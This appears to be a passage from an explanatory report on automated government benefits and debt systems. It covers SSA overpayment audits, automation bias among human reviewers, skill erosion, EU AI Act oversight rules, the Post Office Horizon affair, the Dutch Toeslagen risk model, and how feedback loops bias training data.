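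A second audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Processing Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayments* (2025), covered debts that SSA recorded between October 2021 and September 2023. From a sample of 200, it estimated that SSA had handled 18.5% of about 990,000 debts wrongly or too slowly. Only about 35,000 debts, or 3.5% of the total, were ones that SSA should never have recorded. The other mishandled debts had the wrong amount, or SSA had delayed them or collected them too early. In one of the false debts, the software had spread a person's earnings over a whole year, although he had not worked every month. An employee had already recorded the correct information, but the person didn't appeal and SSA took the money.

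People who questioned their debts often waited a long time. For 17 of the 200 debts, SSA took between 6 and 31 months to handle requests for an explanation, a review or a waiver. It had no deadline for deciding them.

In six cases, staff failed to record that the person had made a request, and the software automatically began to take the money. The auditors estimated that SSA collected more than 29,000 debts, worth about US$49 million, too early. Collection started unless staff recorded a request, so a single missed entry could trigger it. The auditors couldn't determine why staff missed these entries, so overload is only a possible explanation.

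Poor notices probably added to the calls. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayment Notices* (2026) found that 46% of the overpayments reviewed lacked a notice that met the agency's own rules. Common faults were a wrong amount, no explanation of how the overpayment arose, and no mention of the right to challenge it. Someone who gets such a letter has good reason to call even if the debt is real. The auditors concluded that improving notices and the handling of requests could reduce unnecessary work.

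### Moving staff to the phones

SSA lost about 7,500 employees, or 13% of its staff, between January 2025 and January 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy institute that opposes the cuts, attributes the loss to the administration's personnel policies, so the loss is not evidence that overload makes people quit. Evidence for that effect is limited in general. For example, most of what is known about staff departures during Robodebt comes from anonymous staff and a union.

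In May 2025, fewer than half of the people who called SSA's national number reached someone. SSA moved 1,000 field office workers to the phones in July. *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the agency was also moving employees who process retirement and disability claims, and that employees feared backlogs would grow. The reassigned staff got a few hours of training. Dana's manager made much the same move. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes a similar risk, that callers may get through more quickly but then hear that their claim is late because the person who would have processed it is answering phones.

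SSA's own figures are more encouraging. GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that the average time to answer a call fell from 34 minutes in 2024 to 8 minutes, and that the backlog of new disability claims fell from nearly 1.3 million to 853,000. SSA told Congress in November 2025 that its processing centres had cut their backlog of 6 million cases by more than a million.

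Other queues got longer, including the one for disability hearings, which grew by more than 73,000 people to nearly 344,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. The short answer time is also misleading, because callers in August 2025 waited more than an hour to speak to an agent, whether they stayed on hold or asked for a callback. SSA no longer regularly publishes the number of requests in its processing backlog.

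These figures show why an agency has to count everyone who is waiting, whether for a phone call, a letter, an office appointment or an appeal. They don't establish that SSA passed a tipping point. Some of its backlogs shrank during the staff cuts, and the hearings queue may have grown partly because SSA also lost 13% of its judges.

### Estimating the numbers before launch

The error rate comes from the sample of cases that staff rebuilt by hand, and the share of people who make contact can come from the pilot. The pilot's letters need to show a phone number that someone answers, or the estimate will be too low.

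Capacity has to exclude the time staff spend on other work, and that time can change suddenly. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), SSA handled 65% more calls in 2025 than the year before, probably because of a new benefits law.

An agency with old records can estimate r + d by comparing busy weeks with quiet ones. If staff settled 1,100 cases a week when 1,000 people were waiting and 1,000 cases when 2,000 were waiting, each extra person waiting reduced the number settled each week by 0.1. Holidays can distort this estimate because they both lengthen the queue and reduce the number of cases settled. An agency without records can try several values of r + d. The tipping point in the example would be 4,000 at 0.05 and 1,000 at 0.2.

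The error rate is also uncertain, since a sample of 400 cases would only place it between about 16% and 24%. At 16%, there are 800 new cases a week and the tipping point is 4,000. At 24%, there are 1,200, which is all the staff can settle, and the tipping point is zero. The team therefore can't tell from this sample whether the agency has ample spare capacity or none. It could check more cases or start with 5,000 notices a week, where even a 24% error rate would leave the tipping point at 6,000.

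## Testing whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The backlog model assumes that a clerk who gets to a case settles it correctly, which is less certain when the clerk's job is to check a machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for the unexpected, but without regular practice they lose the skills they need to step in. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *Ironies of automation and their implications for public service automation*, as confirming that the problem persists with modern AI.

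An agency can assign a reviewer to every case and still not have meaningful human review if the reviewers lack information, time or authority. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings it had referred to an investigator.

### Why a named reviewer may miss errors

Automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026). Many benefits offices meet all three conditions.

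Screen design can make the bias worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An office creates the same problem if reviewers can approve a notice with one click but have to fill in a form to cancel it.

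Other reviewers lack the time to find the error or the authority to correct it. Each checker at Dana's agency read 1,000 notices in a 40-hour week, or one every 2.4 minutes, which was too little time to call an employer. Training Dana's clerk to resist automation bias would not have helped, because the clerk couldn't cancel notices.

### What misleading predictions did to nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who ran the nursing experiment mentioned earlier, call their method Joint Activity Testing. It measures how people perform when a machine's help is good, mediocre and poor. Most of their projects have had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. The nursing experiment had 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses.

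The participants monitored patients remotely in a simulation, using ten historical intensive-care cases. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. The researchers varied the assistance:

- no help from the algorithm
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the notes

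Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they rated the emergency patients high and the others low.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100% because performance was measured by how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without help they rate emergencies 4 points higher than other cases. A 100% loss removes that gap, and a 120% loss means they rate emergencies 0.8 points lower than other cases.

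AI Frontiers gives no percentage for mediocre predictions. An organisation would need to measure this range itself to find out how bad the predictions can get before the help becomes harmful.

The algorithm got some cases wrong that nurses handled easily on their own. When the nurses had its prediction for these cases, they followed it and confused emergencies with non-emergencies. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the percentage made little difference, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Rayo said the solid red bar showing the percentage "swept everything else away".

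Follow-up analyses suggest that participants missed errors because they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, not because they were lazy. A reminder to stay alert would therefore probably not have helped much.

The experiment is a limited guide to benefits work because nearly all the participants were students and no real patient depended on their decisions. The task also differs, since a nurse has to judge what will happen next, while a benefits clerk can look up what someone earned. The researchers write that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the experiment included only 12 licensed nurses. The results give a benefits office good reason to run its own test, but they don't provide an estimate of how its clerks would perform. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers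 say such a test must at least evaluate people and machine together and include cases where the machine does badly as well as cases where it does well.

### A test for a benefits office

The cases that staff rebuilt by hand before launch are good test material because the office already knows the right answers. A test could work like this:

1. Choose 40 cases and prepare a software result for each. Make some results correct, some slightly wrong, some seriously wrong and some entirely false. Include a few in which the software misses a real overpayment.
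2. Split the reviewers into two groups. One group sees the software's result for the first 20 cases and only the documents for the other 20. The other group does the reverse, so that the office gets answers to every case with and without the software, and nobody sees a case twice.
3. Give reviewers their usual screens, time and powers, and don't tell them how many results are wrong.
4. Compare their answers with the known ones, separately for each level of error. Record how long each answer took.

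The second column of this invented example shows how common each kind of result is in the office's ordinary work:

| Software's result | Share of ordinary notices | Reviewers right without the software | Reviewers right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Slightly too high | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Wages counted twice | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Entirely false debt | 2% | 90% | 45% |

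On the 10% of notices that are wrong, reviewers judge 72% correctly without the software and only 39% with it. A manager who saw only the averages would miss this drop and conclude that the software helps, because reviewers' accuracy across all notices is 79.2% without it and 89.4% with it.

The opening example assumed that Dana's six checkers caught every error in the notices they read. If they caught 39%, they would stop 234 wrong notices a week instead of 600, and 766 would go out. This is almost as many as the 800 that went out when the agency had only two perfect checkers.

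If 20 reviewers each see five entirely false debts with the software's result, the office has 100 decisions. A catch rate of 45% then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because decisions by the same person or about the same case tend to be similar. A test of this size can detect a fall from 90% to 45%, but not one from 50% to 45%.

Reviewers try harder in a test, and a batch with many errors makes them suspicious. So the office can also put a few known errors into the ordinary queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the public. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and cite research on a similar practice in airport security, which projects images of fake threats into X-ray scans of baggage.

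If reviewers miss double-counted wages, a programmer should fix the double counting. AI Frontiers warns against stopping there, since no test will find every fault. The office also needs to help reviewers recognise the next fault, for example by showing them the separate wage records behind each total.

### How an accounting firm lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examined a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and equipment. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated program, the accountants could no longer do the work. This caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

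One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The researchers drew a causal loop model of the firm. In simplified form, and with the notation from the mapping section, it looks like this:

reliance on the software → (+) complacency → (−) attention to the work → (+) skill → (−) reliance on the software

The two minus signs make it a reinforcing loop. As people lose the skill to work by hand, they have to rely on the software even more. According to the researchers, complacency weakens people's awareness of what the process is doing, their efforts to stay competent, and their checking of the output, which is the reviewer's whole job in a benefits office.

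Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard skill loss as harmful when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. Losing a skill that is rarely needed, as when drivers of automatic cars forget how to change gears by hand, need not be harmful. Workers and their managers may not notice a harmful loss until the software fails or disappears, and even then they may not blame the software. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

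The study covered only one firm, and the researchers reconstructed the loss of skills afterwards instead of measuring it over several years. They checked their model with professional accountants, who found that it made sense, but this doesn't show how common the loop is.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before AI assistance was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Some months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a drop of 6%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

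An agency can check for the same loss by having every reviewer decide some cases each month from the documents alone. It also needs reviewers who can work this way because otherwise suspending faulty software will stop benefit decisions altogether.

### When reviewers did overrule the machine

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from government records. The riskiest cases also carry a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

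A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, many of them zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes mostly supported their judgment. Social workers accepted the family for services in more than half of the investigated cases with a score that was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

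Workers had more trouble correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. Outside the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. The study's most encouraging result concerns scores that were too low, but Dana's false debt resembles a score that is too high.

After the launch, the share of the riskiest cases that the workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they hadn't simply ignored the tool, which would also have protected them from its errors. Ignoring a machine after seeing it make mistakes, known as algorithm aversion, does harm when the machine is usually right. A benefits office should therefore count the correct notices that its reviewers wrongly stop.

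De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers could still hear what the caller said, and they had time to open the original records, where the correct values remained. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and nobody expected them to follow the score every time. The tool also didn't explain its score, but the researchers are unsure what effect this had, since an explanation might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the records.

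The researchers could not separate these conditions because they were studying past events. They also don't know whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were slightly wrong, and the "right" score was only what the model would have produced with correct inputs.

The nurses also had original data and still followed bad predictions, so access to the records can't be enough. The call workers also had the call, which the model never used. They were more experienced than the students and were making decisions about real children. Any of these differences could explain their better result. In a benefits office, the equivalent of the call would be a conversation with the person who got the notice, or a payslip that was never entered in the database. A reviewer who sees only the employer's wrong dates will probably repeat the software's mistake.

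The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias covers tasks where people could find out the answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while most research on algorithm aversion covers forecasts. People can find out whether someone owes a debt, so benefits reviewers may be more prone to automation bias than the call workers were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

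### What the reviewer can change

Laws and policies often ask for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the person's role more exactly, using a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

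| Kind of involvement | Number of real questions | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the process | A checker can block a notice but not change it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final result | A caseworker sees the software's calculation and decides the debt |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The software asks whether two names belong to one employer, then whether the work was seasonal, and calculates from the answers |

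Dana's clerk had less power than any of these.

A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't read a list of 2²⁰, or about a million, options, even though choosing one option from that list is mathematically equivalent to answering the twenty questions.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate trivial monitoring with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its sensors picked up the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept misclassifying her and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down, but even an attentive person could hardly have reacted to that warning.

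They favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. If the software had asked someone whether the two spellings belonged to one employer, Dana would not have received her notice. But when people and software both shape a result in many small steps, it is harder to tell which of them caused a mistake. People may also tire of the questions and answer them without thinking.

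More involvement doesn't guarantee better review. The call workers and the nurses both had something close to endpoint action, since they saw a prediction and then made a judgement, but they dealt with errors very differently. Chiodo and colleagues recommend looking at the kind of involvement and at possible failures in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and the outside pressures on that person.

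### Remedies for tired reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues write about people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. These supervisors get so many approval requests that some stop reading them, and the same could easily happen to a checker with 1,000 notices a week. If the software learns from approvals, careless approvals can also make the software worse.

They list more than twenty remedies, most of them drawn from earlier research, but did not test the collection themselves. The evidence for the remedies that best suit a benefits office varies:

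| Remedy | How an office could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the machine's answer | The clerk works out the debt from payslips before opening the software's figure | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Planted errors | Known wrong notices go into the ordinary queue | Research on baggage screening, mainly as a way to measure performance |
| Enforced breaks | Reviewers stop at set times | Research on sustained attention |
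| Rotation | Clerks decide some cases each week without the software | An experiment on monitoring automated systems |
| Better incentives | Reviewers have no targets for notices approved or money recovered | Expert argument, with no experiment cited |
| Tracking requests for evidence | A manager checks whether reviewers ask for more documents when a debt is large | None, since this is a new proposal |

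Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the most direct support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. But people may like such systems less, and working out every debt by hand would use much of the time the software saves. An office could limit the hand calculations to large debts and to people with irregular income.

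Managers can also monitor the reviewers. Reviewers who spend less and less time on each case but approve the same share may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever a manager measures. A clerk who knows that too few cancellations look suspicious might cancel some correct notices. Planted errors are harder to game this way because the office knows the right answer to each one.

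None of this evidence comes from a benefits office. An office that adopts a remedy can repeat its test afterwards to see whether reviewers catch more errors.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

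- watch for signs that the system is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in the system or stop it

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems, including public agencies, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits or to reclaim payments. But according to its recitals, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore probably not cover Robodebt's averaging formula, though it would cover a model trained on past fraud cases.

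When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems. An agency should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them. An agency could give its reviewers a stop button and a training course, and they could still miss 61% of wrong notices, as in the invented test.

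The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply even when the AI Act doesn't, because it covers any automated processing of personal data. Its Article 22 generally prohibits a machine alone from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this prohibition still applies when a person is added who can only let a result stand or stop it. They cite a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A person at the lender nominally made the final decision, but the court treated the score as the automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily.

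## Keeping the system from learning from its own mistakes

An agency usually stores its reviewers' decisions, and someone later uses them to judge the software or train its next version. In the invented review test, reviewers who could see the software's answer approved 95% of correct notices and caught 39% of wrong ones. At those rates, if they read 1,000 notices and 100 are wrong, they approve 855 correct notices and 61 wrong ones, and reject 45 correct notices and 39 wrong ones.

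Anyone who takes these decisions as the truth will conclude that the software is right 91.6% of the time, slightly above its real 90%. The rejections are a bigger problem, because more than half of the rejected notices are correct, and a model trained to recognize errors from them would be using mostly false examples.

Contaminated records can do harm even when the software does not learn from data. In the Post Office Horizon affair, investigators, lawyers and courts drew the wrong conclusions from such records.

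### How Horizon's errors became evidence against branch operators

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Self-employed operators called subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable when Horizon showed more cash than they had. At the end of each accounting period, they had to settle the figures before the branch could start the next. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a lawsuit by about 550 operators, the judge Peter Fraser found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that operators had no way to record a dispute in Horizon.

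Suppose Horizon wrongly shows £12,000 for a branch that holds £10,000. Whatever the operator does next, the record seems to confirm the software:

| What the operator does | What the record then shows | How an investigator may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts in £2,000 of their own money | A shortfall and a repayment | The loss was real |
| Agrees to repay £2,000 later | A debt that the operator accepted | The operator admits the loss |
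| Declares £12,000 in cash | Accounts that balance | Horizon was right, until an audit finds £2,000 missing and a false declaration |

An operator who declares cash that isn't there has to repeat the false declaration the next month and increase it to cover any new shortfall. When auditors finally count the money, they find the whole amount missing and a series of signed accounts that hid it.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed its instructions and saw the figure double. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing about £36,000, though its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money. It refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021),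 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others.

Convictions also made Horizon look more reliable. Another operator, Seema Misra, argued at her trial in 2010 that the system was faulty, and the jury convicted her. A Post Office lawyer then told colleagues that the verdict should discourage others from attacking Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and operators rarely had the data to show this. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence.

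Some entries didn't come from the branch. Fraser found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the operator's knowledge, and that some of these would look as if the operator had made them.

Some shortfalls were real. The Court of Appeal upheld 3 of the 42 convictions it considered in *Hamilton* because it judged that they didn't depend on Horizon's data. But nobody could tell from the accounts alone whether someone had stolen money or was covering up a false shortfall, since in both cases they would have signed for cash that wasn't there. A record from outside the system could sometimes show the difference. In 2015 Horizon recorded one £8,000 delivery of cash to a Scottish branch four times, creating a £24,000 shortfall, and the sender's own figure could show how much had arrived.

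### What the Dutch risk model learned from

The Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, used a model that learned from past cases. It covered rent benefit and childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households receive, according to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. Staff then reviewed as many of the highest-scoring new applications and changes as they had time for.

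The junior finance minister described the model's training in a letter to parliament on 26 November (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The first examples were mostly applications that staff had reviewed and judged correct or incorrect. Later the agency added applications that the model had selected and staff had then reviewed, as well as some that the agency had picked at random.

A second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), dated 8 December, shows that earlier fraud findings also fed the model. The agency used checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of its fraud register as training examples only once, when it built the model in 2013, and the register had no automatic link to the model. However, staff had also put about half of the people in the register on a watch list, and it is unclear how they chose them. For a long time, the agency reviewed every application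 or change from people on this list, and it used the conclusions as training examples for as long as the model ran. Someone who had once come up in a fraud report could therefore supply many training examples even if a neighbour who made the same mistakes supplied none.

Many of the examples may have been mislabeled. Until October 2019, a reviewer who found that a document was missing, or that a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs, could treat the whole application as unjustified. The agency also wrongly cut benefits when people didn't send documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly.

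The agency's later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests how often documents could be missing. It sampled 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff had asked 448 of the applicants for information. They had not received a full reply from 221, and sent only 71 of those a reminder. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so these shares don't apply to all reviews.

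Reviewers knew neither the risk score nor why a case was selected, which should have protected them from automation bias. But the training data still reflected a rule that treated a missing document as a wrong application.

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the almost 93,000 applications that the model selected. This figure comes from the same strict reviews as the training examples, so it does not prove that the model was good at finding errors. The study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

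### Which Dutch loops are documented

The official reports support some of the possible loops much better than others:

| Possible loop | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the fraud register's forerunner became training examples | Documented, but only for 2013 | Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 8 December |
| The watch list led to reviews, and the reviews became training examples | Documented throughout the model's use | Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 8 December |
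| The model's own selections became training examples | Documented | Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 26 November |
| Earlier cuts left people with debts, and the debts raised their risk scores | Each link documented, strength unknown | *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* |
| Reviewers flagged people for manual checks in future | Documented, but rarely led to another review | *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* |
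| These loops made the model select more innocent people over time | Suspected | None |

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from April 2022, shows a feedback loop through debts. People whose rent benefit the model selected for review had an average of 2.9 unpaid repayment claims, worth €4,450, compared with 0.8 claims worth €947 for all recipients. Someone who owed money because of a wrongful cut would look riskier the next time they applied.

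It is hard to tell whether the model got worse over time, but at least one part of it seems to have improved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the agency's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score. That effect shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The agency removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

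But the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, a rough measure of how long they had lived in the country. Half of the people it selected for childcare reviews had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. This indicator may have partly replaced nationality in determining who was selected. The 2022 analysis couldn't separate the indicators' effects, because the model weighed them in combination and their weights kept changing. The agency also couldn't recover the 2014 indicator scores from its archive. An agency that wants to check for a feedback loop later has to keep every version of the model, with its training data and scores.

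The risk model accounts for only part of the scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 are officially recognised victims. The agency did not use the model to choose whom to review in its group investigations, which mostly targeted parents who used a suspect childcare provider. However, a screening team involved in launching those investigations could see the model's scores.

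The agency stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It kept using the last set of scores until July 2020 to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other authorities. Results already in other people's files can therefore remain in use after a model is turned off.

### Five ways a decision can return to the model

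The watch list and the unpaid debts affected different parts of the Dutch system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part that a decision changes. They checked their classification against 27 papers on the subject. The last column adds examples from benefits work:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Pagan and colleagues' example | In a benefits office |
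|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Groups that a college often rejects stop applying | People stop claiming after a false accusation |
| Individual | The person's real situation | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | A false debt makes someone poorer |
| Feature | What the record shows about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | An unpaid debt raises a risk score |
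| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Harsh repayment terms cause missed payments |
| ML model | Which cases become training data | A lender learns only about people who got loans | Only reviewed files become examples |

Sampling and ML model loops can leave part of the population out of the data. Feature and outcome loops can make the records a poorer measure of what the agency wants to know. With an individual loop, the records can accurately describe a situation that earlier unfair decisions created, so checking the data for errors won't find the problem.

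People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call such loops "adversarial", though they don't mean the person is malicious. Operators who covered up Horizon's false shortfalls fit this description, since they changed the record to avoid the consequences of an error.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups. In their test of the outcome loop, interest in the item averaged 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20%, and withholding it lowered the chance by 20%. The model started without bias, but the researchers retrained it as new clicks came in, and its own recommendations had influenced those clicks. After about 10,000 steps, it settled into overestimating one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimating the other's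 by about 0.2.

The sampling loop instead cut one group from 504 users to 89. The feature loop removed a bias that the researchers had built in, because fresh clicks gradually corrected a wrong first estimate of people's interests. Retraining on new data can therefore help when the new data are accurate. The size of each effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, so the 0.2 figure is not an estimate for any real system.

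### Finding errors only where someone looks

The ML model loop can run away if a system counts only what its own searches find. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled a city with two districts. Each day the police choose one district to patrol, with probability equal to its share of recorded crime, and add any crime they discover there to the record.

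Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the record happens to begin with 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. A then gets about 60% of the patrols, which discover about 60% of the new crimes. Nothing moves A's share back towards the correct 50%. If A has even slightly more crime than B, its share slowly rises towards 100%, and the police almost stop visiting B.

Ensign and colleagues propose throwing away some of the discoveries. If A gets a share p of the patrols, the police keep each crime they find in A with probability 1 − p, and each crime they find in B with probability p. Where a and b are the true crime rates, the expected additions to the record are

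A: p × a × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × b × p

Both contain p(1 − p), so the new entries are in the ratio a to b, whatever the earlier record. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop but don't remove it. These results come from mathematics and from simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, so they show how the loop could run but not how strongly it has run in any particular city.

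A benefits agency can make the same mistake. If it reviews 1,000 files from single parents and 100 from couples, and 5% of each group contain an error, it will record 50 errors by single parents and 5 by couples. The rates are equal, but the agency can see this only if it also keeps records of the reviews that found no error. The Dutch agency kept correct applications as examples, which helps explain how the weight of nationality could fall. Comparing rates still isn't enough if staff pick the most suspicious files in one group and ordinary files in the other.

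### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Reviewing more files doesn't fix the outcome loop, because the records may be accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, describes this loop mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

Suppose an agency predicts that θ% of a group will miss a repayment, and sets harsher terms the higher the prediction is. If it predicted zero and set the easiest terms, 10% would miss a payment. Each percentage point added to the prediction causes another ε points of missed payments. Every year the agency retrains the model on the latest results, so the next prediction is

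θ(next) = 10 + εθ

| Prediction | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After 1 retraining | 15% | 21% |
| After 2 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| After 3 | 18.8% | 46.4% |
| After 4 | 19.4% | 61.1% |
| In the long run | 20% | Keeps growing until it reaches a limit |

At ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20%, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. At ε = 1.1, each rise in the prediction causes a larger rise in missed payments, so the prediction diverges.

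The general result depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how quickly the slope of the model's error measure can change as the data or the settings change.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the least amount by which the error measure curves upwards around the best settings. More curvature means that a shift in the data moves the best settings less.

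Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If the error measure in the example is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, β and γ are both 1, so the limit is ε = 1. Above the limit, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to.

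A stable model can still be misleading. At ε = 0.5 the agency predicts that 20% will miss a payment, and 20% do. The model will look perfectly calibrated on any ordinary accuracy test, although it predicts twice as many missed payments as there would be if the agency didn't act on its predictions. The agency could discover this only by giving a random group the easiest terms and seeing that 10% of them miss a payment.

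### How people absorb and amplify a machine's bias

A feedback loop can also involve the judgement of the people who supply the training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. The first participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on those answers chose it 65% of the time. When the right answer is hard to see, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards the more common answer, which enlarges a small bias.

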